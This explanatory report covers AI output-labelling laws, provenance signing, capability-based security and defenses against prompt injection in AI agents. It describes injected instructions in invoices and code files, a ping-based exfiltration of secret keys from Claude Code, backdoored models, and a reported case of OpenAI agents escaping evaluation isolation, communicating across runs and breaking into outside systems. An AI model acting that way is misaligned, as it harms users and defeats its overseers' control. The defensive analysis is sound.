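*Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 71 new laws, policies and proposals on false or harmful online information in 2025, up from 11 in 2016. Since 2023, new measures have focused more on platforms, remedies for victims and the provenance of content.

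| Duty | Start date | In force on December 5, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| EU: providers of generative AI systems that reach the market on or after August 2, 2026 must mark the output | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| EU: providers of older generative AI systems must do the same | December 2, 2026 | Yes |
| California: large AI providers must label output and offer a free detection tool | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
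| California: large online platforms must detect, keep and display certain provenance data | January 1, 2027 | No |
| California: makers of cameras and other recording devices must offer users a hidden record of origin | January 1, 2028 | No |

The EU duty comes from Article 50(2) of the AI Act, which covers synthetic audio, images, video and text. Providers must mark output as artificial in a machine-readable way, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, sets the later date for older systems. Providers have to comply only as far as is technically feasible, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Article 50(2) doesn't require a newspaper or a camera maker to sign genuine photographs.

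California's rules apply to AI providers with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Each provider's detection tool must let people check whether that provider's own system made or altered an image, video or audio file, according to the official summary in the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025). Someone who doubts a picture may therefore have to try several companies' tools.

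Providers must also embed a hidden disclosure and offer users a visible one, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). The law calls the visible label a "manifest disclosure," which is unrelated to a C2PA manifest. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*.

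The duty to keep provenance data would help Lena's photo most, but it doesn't start until January. Until then, California's act doesn't stop a social media site from removing her record. Young and colleagues also worry that platforms will display any data stored in a widely used format, including the unsigned date and camera details that most photos already carry. Anyone can edit those details in seconds, for example to pass off a photo of an old flood as one taken today.

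They also criticize California's requirement that disclosures be, to the extent technically feasible, "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove." Beginners can remove visible labels, and skilled attackers can remove even the best hidden ones.

These California dates come from the act as amended in 2025 and may change. Another bill, SB 1000, would remove the user threshold for providers, among other changes. The state Senate had passed it 33 to 1 when an Assembly committee considered it in June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026). Governor Newsom announced a group of new AI laws on September 30, so companies preparing for January should check whether SB 1000 became law and what the final version requires.

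### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Good fakes also help people who want to deny something real. A mayor recorded taking a bribe can say that AI made the recording, and the more convincing fakes the public has seen, the more plausible this sounds. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Labels on AI output don't remove it, because the mayor can say the forger used a generator that adds no label.

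An attacker can use even accurate labels to create doubt. In one attack that Young and colleagues describe, the attacker makes a trivial change to a real photo with an AI editing tool, and the tool correctly signs a record that AI modified the picture. If a website then displays only "AI-modified," the attacker can present the label as evidence that the event never happened. Displaying the edited area and the original picture makes the trick much less effective.

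Signing at the source is a better defense against claims that a real file is fake. Young and colleagues call a signature on the original file the only trustworthy one. If someone says that Lena's bridge picture is AI-made, the newspaper can produce her original with the camera's signature and a trusted timestamp, even if every copy on social media has lost its record. Newsrooms should therefore keep the originals. The accuser then has to claim that someone staged the scene, stole a key or tampered with the camera. Those claims are more specific than "it's AI," and investigators can look into them.

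The signature won't persuade people who distrust the newspaper and the camera maker. It also doesn't help a bystander whose phone can't sign pictures. Some witnesses whose phones can sign may choose not to because they fear the record could identify them. As signed pictures become common, officials may find it easier to dismiss unsigned evidence of abuses.

Software can certify some unsigned pictures after they are made, but this is getting harder. *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication* (Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that runs an image generator in reverse to find an input that would reproduce a given picture. If the result is very close, anyone with that generator could have made the picture, so the method does not certify it. If none of the tested generators can reproduce the picture well, the method certifies it as authentic.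 The researchers set the threshold for closeness so that the method wrongly certifies at most 1% of generated pictures.

The researchers tried the method on 3,000 pictures from Reddit. A generator from 2022 failed to reproduce 1,116 of them, or 37%, but generators from 2024 failed on only 55 to 79, less than 3%. The method can test only generators that the researchers can run themselves, so a private generator could reproduce even more.

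Later analysis may no longer be able to show that a picture is genuine, which is a strong reason to sign important pictures when they are taken. When a witness sends an unsigned video, a newsroom still has to do the slower work of calling the witness, identifying the street and looking for other footage of the same event.

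## Giving an AI agent only the authority its task needs

A signed record can help a reader decide whether to trust a file, but an AI agent may act on the file before anyone checks it. The harm then depends on what the agent is allowed to do. Programmers ran into this problem decades before AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a legitimate program destroyed a company's billing records.

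### The compiler that overwrote the bills

In about 1977, a company called Tymshare rented out computer time to customers who shared a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded statistics about its use in a file called STAT, in a system directory called SYSX, so the operators gave it permission to write files in SYSX. It also wrote debugging output to any file the customer named.

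The same directory held the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and entered it as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to BILL, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records with debugging output.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler can't refuse every file outside the customer's directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX either, since someone with rights to that directory might want output there. Banning the name BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed. Tymshare did add a way for the compiler to specify whether it was using the customer's permission or its own. But some programs soon needed more than two choices, and by then the rule for opening a file contained fourteen "ands" and "ors."

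Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. The flaw was that the customer supplied the name of a file, while the right to write to it came from the operators. An AI agent makes the same mistake when it takes an account number from a forged invoice and uses Dana's login to enter it in a supplier's bank details.

### References that carry their own permission

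Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, so that each reference to a file carries the right to use it. The operators give the compiler a capability for STAT, and the customer gives it another for the debugging file. A customer who can't write to BILL has no capability for that file to give the compiler, and can't make the compiler write to it just by naming it.

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn of MIT introduced the word "capability" in 1966, before the Tymshare incident, in a design for an operating system, according to *Early Capability Architectures*. In their design, each computation had a list of capabilities. Each capability pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not change it.

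Most software instead runs with what *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) calls ambient authority, meaning rights that a program exercises without selecting them. The paper compares this to a world where doors have no keys and open for anyone permitted to enter. Miller's *Robust Composition* (2006) gives the example of Solitaire, which needs some memory and processing time, a window and the player's clicks. On the desktop systems of the time, it ran with all of the player's rights and could have deleted the player's files. An agent that uses Dana's login likewise has more rights than its task needs, and any request that a piece of text gets it to make is made with her rights.

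In an object-capability system, a program starts with the capabilities its creator gives it and gets others only by creating a resource or receiving a capability from another program. A program can pass on a capability only if it also holds a capability for the recipient. For example, Dana's mail program can give a translation program access to an invoice only if the mail program can already reach both. An operator can therefore isolate a program by not connecting it to anything that matters.

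Attenuation means passing on fewer rights than one holds. Miller describes doing this with a small go-between program that forwards some requests and ignores others. Suppose Dana's software has full access to the supplier records. It can give the agent a go-between that can look up those records but has no function for changing them. The agent has no reference to the records themselves, so it can't bypass the go-between.

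A similar arrangement lets Dana's software revoke the agent's access. Miller and his colleagues describe a forwarder in two connected parts. The agent gets one part, which passes its requests along, and Dana's software keeps the other, which acts as a switch. Once the software turns the switch off, the agent's reference stops working, and so does every copy the agent has passed on. The method dates from 1974, but many researchers continued to believe that nobody could revoke access in a capability system. Revocation doesn't erase information the agent copied while it had access.

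People can grant capabilities without thinking about permissions. Suppose Dana clicks "attach" in a program that has no access to her disk. The operating system, not the program, opens a window showing her files. She picks one invoice, and the system gives the program a capability for that file alone. Her choice both names the file and grants access to it. Upload buttons on websites already work much like this, since the site receives only the file a visitor picks and can't browse the rest of the disk. An AI agent that controls Dana's mouse could pick the files itself, so the window has to be out of the agent's reach.

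Miller and colleagues point out that a program using capabilities can still become a confused deputy if it tries every capability it holds until one works. An agent that can pay 50 suppliers and reads mail from all of them could be tricked into paying the wrong one. It is safer to start a fresh agent for each invoice and give it the right to pay only that invoice's supplier.

### Carrying a restricted right between computers

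Within one computer, the operating system can stop programs from inventing references. Between computers, a capability has to be sent as data, which any recipient can copy or edit. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduced a token that its holder can restrict further but can't make more powerful.

The design uses HMAC, a hash of a message computed with a secret key. Computing the HMAC without the key is impractical. Unlike a digital signature, an HMAC requires the same key for making and checking it.

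Suppose Dana wants an agent to pay North Paving up to $500 before 18:00 today. The city's payment service has a secret key K. It creates a token with an identifier, id, and computes a first signature:

sig₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Dana's software then adds restrictions. For each one, it uses the current signature as the key for the next:

sigᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sigᵢ, restrictionᵢ)

| Restriction | Text | New signature |
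|---|---|---|
| restriction₀ | operation = pay | sig₁ |
| restriction₁ | supplier = 318 (North Paving's number in the city's records) | sig₂ |
| restriction₂ | amount ≤ $500 | sig₃ |
| restriction₃ | time before 18:00 today | sig₄ |

The agent receives the identifier, the four restrictions in readable form and sig₄, but not the earlier signatures. When the agent requests a payment, the service recomputes the chain from K and compares the result with sig₄. If they match, the service checks each restriction against the request.

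Adding a restriction takes only the latest signature, so Dana's software can do it without contacting the payment service, and the agent could lower the limit to $200 by itself. To remove the deadline, the agent would need sig₃, which it has no practical way to work out from sig₄. If the agent changes "$500" to "$5,000" in the text, the chain the service computes no longer ends in sig₄.

Now suppose that hidden instructions in an invoice take over the agent completely, and that this token is the only right it holds:

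| What the hijacked agent tries | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $480 to supplier 318 at 15:00 | Accepted | Every restriction holds |
| Pay $480 to the attacker | Refused | Wrong supplier |
| Pay $5,000 to supplier 318 | Refused | Over the limit |
| Change supplier 318's bank details | Refused | Not a payment |
| Delete the deadline and pay at 19:00 | Refused | The signature doesn't fit |
| Pay $500 to supplier 318 forty times before 18:00 | Accepted | Each payment is within the limit |

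The last attempt costs the city $20,000, because the restriction limits each payment but not the total. To prevent this, the service has to record how much the agent has spent under each identifier, or accept each identifier only once. The service also has to take North Paving's account number from its own records. If a fraudster has already changed those records, the agent will pay the fraudster with a valid token. If the agent also has Dana's ordinary login, a hijacker will use that instead of the token.

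Anyone who holds a macaroon can use it, including a thief, but this one would let a thief do little except pay North Paving until 18:00. Macaroons take so little computing to make that they can expire within seconds. A restriction can also require fresh proof from another service, for example that Dana is still logged in.

Only the service that issued a macaroon can check it, because checking requires K, and anyone with K could make an unrestricted token. Biscuit, a similar token, avoids this by using public-key signatures. In a talk on macaroons, Madden (2024) listed the lack of a standard and an awkward main software library among the reasons not to use them. An office with a single payment service can do without the chain. The service can store the restrictions in its own database and give the agent a long random reference number, though Dana's software then has to contact the service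 to create each narrower grant.

### An audit of agent frameworks

Most developers build the wrapper around a model with a framework, a ready-made library that passes the model's requests to tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited three frameworks: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read specific versions of their public code to see whether each framework, by default, checks the values in a tool call against a policy before running the tool.

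All three frameworks let developers choose which tools an agent can use, but none of them checks the values by default. LangChain usually checks that the values have the right format, which stops an amount written in letters but accepts an attacker's account number. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer limit the kinds of action and use a key with restricted rights. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplies. In effect, the frameworks treat offering a tool as permission to use it in any way. (Mellafe Zuvic calls choosing the tools "capability gating," but a general payment tool isn't a capability in Hardy's sense, because it doesn't say whom the agent may pay.)

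To demonstrate the gap, he connected LangChain to a mock payment system and scripted a request to switch a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, as a hijacked model might. LangChain made the change. He then sent the same request through his own program, ScopeGate, which refused it because the account wasn't on an approved list.

ScopeGate is a reference monitor, a component outside the AI model that checks every action against a policy before the action takes effect. It refuses any tool the policy doesn't list, any restricted value that isn't on the approved list and any amount over a ceiling. For some actions it also requires a unique key, so that a repeated request doesn't cause a second payment. If the check itself fails with an error, ScopeGate refuses the action.

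ScopeGate stopped all 48 attacks in a prepared set and all 29 unauthorized calls from an AI attacker that saw the reason for each refusal. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls. These samples are small, and even with no successes in 29 attempts, the attacker's true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 10%. But comparing an account number with a list is simple, so the tests are mainly a check for programming mistakes.

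They found that an earlier version of ScopeGate accepted a payment whose amount was "NaN," a computer's code for "not a number." Computers treat the comparison "NaN is greater than 500" as false, so a check that refuses only amounts over the $500 limit lets NaN through. The corrected version accepts only finite numbers between zero and the limit.

The audit covers defaults in public code. Developers can add their own checks, and Stripe's servers may have some that Mellafe Zuvic couldn't see, so it can't show how many agents in use lack such checks.

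*Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reached the same conclusion about LangGraph by running it, and about two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, by inspecting their code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, did somewhat better because its access tokens are short-lived and each is tied to one server. Dantuluri and Sundi also built a monitor and simulated an environment with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked helper agent could carry out all 8,100 with an ordinary broad token, but only 1.5 on average with narrow ones.

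Both figures follow from the setup. The broad token reached everything because it was set up to grant full access, and the narrow tokens covered about 1.5 actions each because the simulation assigned tasks of that size. The speed measurement is more informative. Each check took about 2.6 millionths of a second on a laptop, so developers can't reasonably skip checks to save time. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product of this kind.

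The missing checks matter more because models often fall for attacks. Mellafe Zuvic reports a separate test of 27 models, in which 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorized action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. These are attempts in a test environment, and he wrote the attacks himself. One flagship never attempted the action, so choosing a better model can help a lot. But companies tend to use cheaper models for high-volume work such as answering customers, where many strangers can send the agent text.

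### Permissions written for one task

A fixed list suits an agent that pays the same suppliers every month. A general assistant keeps getting new kinds of tasks, and its rights tend to accumulate. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), by the code-security toolmaker Semgrep, describes an agent connected to files, a database, email and a command line. The agent has all of this access during every task, so an instruction hidden in an email can lead it to run commands. MCP's authorization rules determine whether a user may use a server, but not whether a particular task should involve it.

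Semgrep proposes that agents request capabilities for each task. To summarize quarterly reports, an agent would ask to list and read files in one folder for a few minutes. If a report contains a hidden instruction to delete all files, the server refuses because the agent has no capability to delete them. A hijacked agent could also ask for broader rights, so whoever issues the capabilities has to compare each request with what the user wanted and can't rely on the agent's stated purpose.

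In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) try to automate that comparison. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a separate language model reads the user's request and the trusted tool descriptions, then drafts permissions that specify which tools the agent may use, where important values must come from, and a budget. Ordinary program code then checks each tool call against these permissions.

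In the ToolFence example, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill. An attacker's message leads the agent to propose paying the same amount through the same payment tool, but to another account. A list of allowed tools would accept this call, but ToolFence blocks it because the account number didn't come from the bill. If the bill is forged, though, the attacker's account number does come from the bill and passes this check.

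Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks. With the model Qwen3-max, the share of attacks that achieved the attacker's goal fell from 21.2% to zero. The share of ordinary tasks the agent completed also fell, by 2.0 percentage points. In a subset of runs, ToolFence had an overhead of 1.63 times, compared with 12.95 times for CaMeL, a defense that tracks untrusted data.

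When a task needs a permission that the draft left out, another language model decides whether to add it. This conflicts with Mellafe Zuvic's rule that no part of a policy may come from a model's output, because an injection that corrupts the agent's call could corrupt the policy too. ToolFence's first draft mostly avoids that danger, since the drafting model reads nothing the attacker wrote. The later reviews are riskier because the agent proposing the action has read the attacker's text, and an attacker who knows about the reviewer can try to fool it too. The zero on AgentDojo is encouraging, but for payments, a limit that no model can raise seems wiser.

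### How narrow grants become broad

Every refusal interrupts someone's work, and granting the agent broader authority ends the interruptions. Li and colleagues cite evidence that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts. Even under Semgrep's plan, a server would treat a call without a capability as an old-style request during the changeover and apply the agent's full rights. That makes the scheme easier to adopt, but a hijacked agent could get around it by leaving the capability out.

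A permission can also allow more than it appears to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which needed human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but not for "ping," which tests whether another computer responds. Before contacting a computer, ping looks up its name on the internet. Hidden instructions in a code file got the agent to read secret keys and include them in the name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker. Whoever exempted ping from approval probably thought it was a harmless test and didn't consider what an agent could put in the name.

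Organizations can counter this drift by making permissions expire unless someone renews them, and by comparing the permissions an agent holds with the ones it uses. If an agent has 40 permissions and has used six in the past three months, the other 34 are candidates for removal. Some will turn out to be needed for a year-end task, and someone will have to restore them quickly.

It is also hard to know in advance what a task needs. A phone app has a fairly fixed purpose, so its developer can list the necessary permissions, but an agent's purpose changes with each request. An agent asked to reply to an email with a certain file from a shared drive may have to search the drive and open several similar files to find the right one. An instruction like "don't share anything sensitive" is even harder to translate into enforceable rules, because what counts as sensitive depends on the situation.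 *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such instructions reliably as an unsolved research problem.

A file chooser removes much of the need to predict what access an agent will require, because the user grants access when the need arises. That works while Dana is at her desk, but an agent working overnight would stall at the first request. For unattended work, an office can base the limits on what it can afford to lose. It may not know which invoices will arrive tonight, but it can limit the agent to spending $500 before morning and paying only suppliers already on file.

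### Misuse within the grant

An agent with narrow authority can still misuse it. An agent that may pay North Paving $500 can pay it for work the company never did, and an agent that may only read reports can write a false summary of them. Rights that look harmless separately can also be dangerous together. An agent that can both read customer files and send messages can leak the files, even though reading them is safe if the agent can't send anything, and sending messages is safer if it has nothing confidential to send. Reviewers should therefore look at all of an agent's rights together.

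Narrow authority lets the owner work out the worst case. If the service enforces a $500 daily spending limit and nobody notices the misuse for 20 working days, the city pays out at most $10,000, all of it to a known supplier it can ask for a refund. In the Baltimore fraud, one change of bank details sent far more than that to a stranger.

### A deceived agent and one with aims of its own

A reference monitor enforces the limit whatever the agent's reason for trying to exceed it. If the ceiling is $500, it blocks a $5,000 payment whether the agent has misread the invoice, followed an attacker's hidden instruction or pursued some aim of its own. Mellafe Zuvic makes this point about models secretly trained to misbehave when they see a trigger phrase. Such a backdoor may be very hard to find in the model, but the monitor blocks the resulting unauthorized call as it would any other.

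An agent with aims of its own, though, may test the limits on its authority harder than an outside attacker would. Someone who hides an instruction in an invoice usually can't see how the office's system is set up. The agent is inside the system, can see which requests fail, and may have thousands of tasks in which to look for a gap.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes agents finding such gaps without an outside attacker. OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluation, with some of the models' safeguards switched off. It had separated the runs and restricted their network connections, but the agents shared a service for fetching software packages, which they used to communicate between runs and reach the internet. While pursuing their evaluation tasks, they broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an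 OpenAI research cluster.

The package service was a confused deputy, like Tymshare's compiler. The agents supplied addresses, and the service contacted those addresses using its own network rights. If those rights had covered only approved package sites, the service could not have passed on requests to other addresses. OpenAI would still have had to stop the agents from leaving messages for each other in the service's shared storage.

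## Keeping untrusted text from steering an agent's actions

Narrow authority limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the agent may still pay the wrong invoice or write a false report with the permissions it has. Other safeguards are designed to prevent untrusted content from determining the agent's actions.

These safeguards are needed because a language model receives everything as one stream of text. When Dana asks an agent to summarize an email, the operator's rules, her request and the email all reach the model in the same form. A developer can put markers around the email, but nothing guarantees that the model will treat the marked text differently.

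Databases once had a similar problem. Websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type part of a command and change what the database did. Programmers solved this by fixing the structure of the command before adding the visitor's text, so the database never reads that text as a command. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this works because database commands have a strict grammar. English doesn't separate commands from data in this way. "Please forward this to accounts" is an instruction if Dana writes it to her agent, but only data if it appears in an email she wants summarized. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements in which current models failed to distinguish instructions from data, and neither better prompts nor further training reliably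 fixed this.

### Teaching the model to resist

Many defenses act on the model or the text it reads. Some use a second model to screen the text for suspicious instructions, and others train the agent's model to ignore them. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey anything inside the marks.

In 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses, most of which were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. The earlier tests had used fixed sets of attacks, while Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defense and keeps adjusting. According to Narisetty and colleagues, these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve, and more than 95% against spotlighting. Human attackers reached a success rate of 100%.

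There is also a theoretical reason not to rely on marking, which helps only to the extent that the model follows it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that no marking scheme protects an agent whose model may behave in any way at all, because the model could still treat the marked text as an instruction.

AI companies now publish their own test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* give these figures from 2026:

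| Model and date of figures | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Agent using a screen, one attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Same, by the 200th attempt | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Same, by the 200th attempt, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Browser agent, per attempt, no safeguards | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, May | Same, with safeguards | 0.5% |
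| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna, August | Instructions hidden in content the agent reads | 3.77%, 3.32% and 2.94% |

The companies use different tests, so the table can't show whose model is safer. Results also depend heavily on the setting. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without safeguards. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 model got the best result yet on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, but performed about as well as Opus 4.8 in agent tests overall. Newer models, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, may do better.

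As with imperfect detectors of fakes, a low success rate per attempt gives limited protection when an attacker can easily try many times. At 17.8% per attempt, at least one success in 200 attempts would be almost certain if the attempts were independent. They aren't, and the measured figure was 78.6%, presumably because the attack fails in some test scenarios however often it is repeated. Even so, an office shouldn't let an agent's control of a bank account depend on rates like these.

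### A planner that doesn't read the email

Alternatively, ordinary software can enforce the separation. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) propose that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

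In the simplest design, the model only translates a customer's request into one of a few fixed actions, such as showing a link to the last order, and never receives the results. A more flexible design can search a folder for invoices by giving each file to a separate model that may answer only "yes" or "no." A malicious file can still be misclassified as an invoice, but it can't make the agent open other files.

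A general assistant needs more freedom than that. The dual-LLM design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. The planner can use tools but never receives untrusted content, which goes to a reader that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the reader's answers in named variables. The planner can instruct the software to send a variable's contents to someone without receiving those contents itself.

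CaMeL, the defense mentioned earlier, develops this design further. Its planner writes a complete program before the agent reads anything from outside. An ordinary software interpreter then runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these records against a policy before each tool call.

Suppose Dana tells such an agent, "Send today's schedule to my boss, john.doe@city.example." Someone outside the city has sent her a calendar invitation with a hidden instruction to email the supplier list to a stranger.

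1. The planner receives Dana's request and a list of tools, but not the calendar. It writes three lines:

   `schedule = calendar.read(today)`
   `summary = reader("list these by time", schedule)`
   `email.send(to="john.doe@city.example", body=summary)`

2. The interpreter runs the first line. It stores the calendar entries under the name "schedule" and records that outsiders may have written some of them.
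3. The interpreter gives the entries to the reader, which comes across the hidden instruction. Even if the reader obeys, it has no email tool and no access to the supplier list. It can only return text, which the interpreter stores as "summary" with the same record of its origin.
4. Before running the last line, the interpreter checks that the address came from Dana and that John may see her calendar. Both are true, so it sends the email.

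The invitation can't add a second email, change the recipient or fetch the supplier list, but it can still change the text of the email John receives. It might make the reader leave out a meeting or invent one, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed plan doesn't prevent this. The interpreter could reduce the problem by accepting only times and titles that match the calendar exactly.

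On AgentDojo, the set of agent tasks with planted attacks, CaMeL with OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections that CaMeL was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Tokens are the units of text AI companies use to measure and bill for model use.

### Labels that follow the data

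Now suppose Dana asks the agent to reply to North Paving's latest email with the requested form. The planner can still write the steps in advance, but the recipient and the form depend on the email. The interpreter has to keep treating these values as possibly supplied by a stranger, even after several programs have copied or reformatted them.

Microsoft's FIDES system labels each message and tool result by how trusted and how confidential it is. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the lower trust level and the higher confidentiality level. For example, combining a trusted, confidential supplier record with an untrusted, public email produces an untrusted, confidential result. A rule that payments need trusted data would then stop the agent from paying an account named in that result, and another rule would stop it from sending the result outside the city.

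Narisetty and colleagues trace this approach to K. J. Biba's integrity rules from the 1970s. Under those rules, a program that reads less trusted data becomes less trusted itself and can no longer change more trusted data.

FIDES, unlike CaMeL, calls its planner again for each action, but it hides the contents of tool results from the planner. This lets the agent change its plan as it works, but it can use many more tokens. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the planner the whole history at every step.

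### Rules for each tool call

Progent can protect an existing agent without rebuilding it. Much like the reference monitors described earlier, a program between the agent and its tools checks the name and arguments of each call against a set of rules. A language model writes the rules for each task and can update them as the agent works, but the program checks the calls without using a model.

Progent's developers reported that it reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, which both ran the agent and wrote the rules. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and ran the test three times.

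| Application | Attack success, undefended | With Progent | Tasks completed under attack, undefended | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack (team chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The workspace tasks can't show whether Progent improves security, because the attacks on them failed even without it. The weak model answered the user's question and ignored the planted instruction. Excluding workspace, Progent reduced average attack success from about 39% to 6%. But with Progent, the agent completed 40% fewer tasks overall, though no fewer in banking, and needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

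The researchers also tried an attack on the model that updates the rules, presenting the malicious action as a harmless step the user had already approved. It succeeded 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. They suspect that the gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The low success rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defense. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind.

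A model that can loosen the agent's rules after reading untrusted content is still an obvious target. An office could let the model tighten the rules but require a person to loosen them, though the agent would then stop more often.

### Checking the source and the authority just before each action

A tool's description can also carry an attack. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives the example of an email tool whose instructions tell the model how to compose each message. A safe version uses a fixed template, while a malicious version tells the model to include a password. Both versions have identical code, so a reviewer who examines only the code can't tell them apart. The difference appears when the agent proposes a particular message.

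PACE therefore checks each call just before it runs. It first freezes the call so that the arguments can't change during the check. Then it asks two questions:

- Could untrusted or secret data have influenced a risky action? PACE keeps a graph of where data came from and where it went, and looks for a path from such data to the action.
- Did the user authorize this action? PACE turns the user's request into permissions that cover the purpose, resource, arguments, budget and expiry time. Text that a model generates can't add to them.

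The source check blocks far more useful work than the authority check. In a test with the model Qwen-3.8-27B on a selection of AgentDojo cases, the undefended agent completed 76.8% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time. Either check alone reduced attack success to zero, but the agent completed 13.6% of tasks with the source check, compared with 64.6% with the authority check. The source check blocks more because, once an agent reads outside content, untrusted data soon influences almost everything it does. On another benchmark, AgentDyn, the source check proposed an intervention for 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls.

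The tested version of PACE gets around this by letting the authority check override a block from the source check. This makes the agent useful again, but the paper's proof that the system cuts off untrusted influence doesn't cover calls allowed this way. The proof applies to a stricter version that the researchers didn't test.

Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three model families. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14. On the full benchmarks, it lowered normal task performance by at most three percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the worst group of AgentDojo attacks succeeded 100% of the time without a defense and 8.1% with PACE. OpenAI reported an average of 2.94% for the same model in its own tests. Part of the gap comes from comparing a worst case with an average, but it also shows that one company's figure is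 a poor guide to how a model will do with different tools and attacks.

PACE did less well on another benchmark, InjecAgent, where attacks on Luna still succeeded 30.8% of the time. In the smaller set of AgentDyn tasks used to compare the checks, task completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3% with PACE. An adaptive search for attacks succeeded on none of 30 targets, compared with 21 for the undefended agent, but 30 targets are too few to rule out a success rate of about 11%. Someone also has to describe each tool's possible effects accurately, because PACE can't check an effect that nobody listed.

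The same study casts doubt on some earlier results. When its researchers ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with Luna, the most effective group of attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time. FIDES did worse than no defense on a set of web tasks. Adding a label check shouldn't make an agent easier to hijack, so the way FIDES was adapted to that benchmark may explain the result. Developers of a competing system ran these comparisons, so an independent group should repeat them.

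### Agents that work through a screen

An agent that operates a computer normally looks at the screen before every click, and anything on the screen may come from a stranger. A planner that can't see untrusted content therefore seems a poor fit for this kind of agent. Foerster and colleagues got around this by having the planner write instructions in advance for what the agent might find, such as "if a login page appears, do this; otherwise, do that." A reader reports what is on the screen, and the interpreter follows the matching branch.

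These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for CaMeL on AgentDojo. Many of the branches never run, because they cover situations that don't arise.

The researchers report that the design kept up to 57% of the performance of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The undefended agent had solved 109 tasks that the benchmark could score automatically. The protected version solved 57% of those in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt. Five attempts are useful if the office can tell which one worked and the failures do no harm, but less so if a failed attempt has already sent an email.

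The design stops a web page from adding actions to the plan, but false content on the screen can still make the reader report something untrue and send the agent down a bad branch of a sound plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It is hard to catch with a policy because a click at the same point might close a notice or open a malicious site, whereas a call to an email tool names a recipient that software can check.

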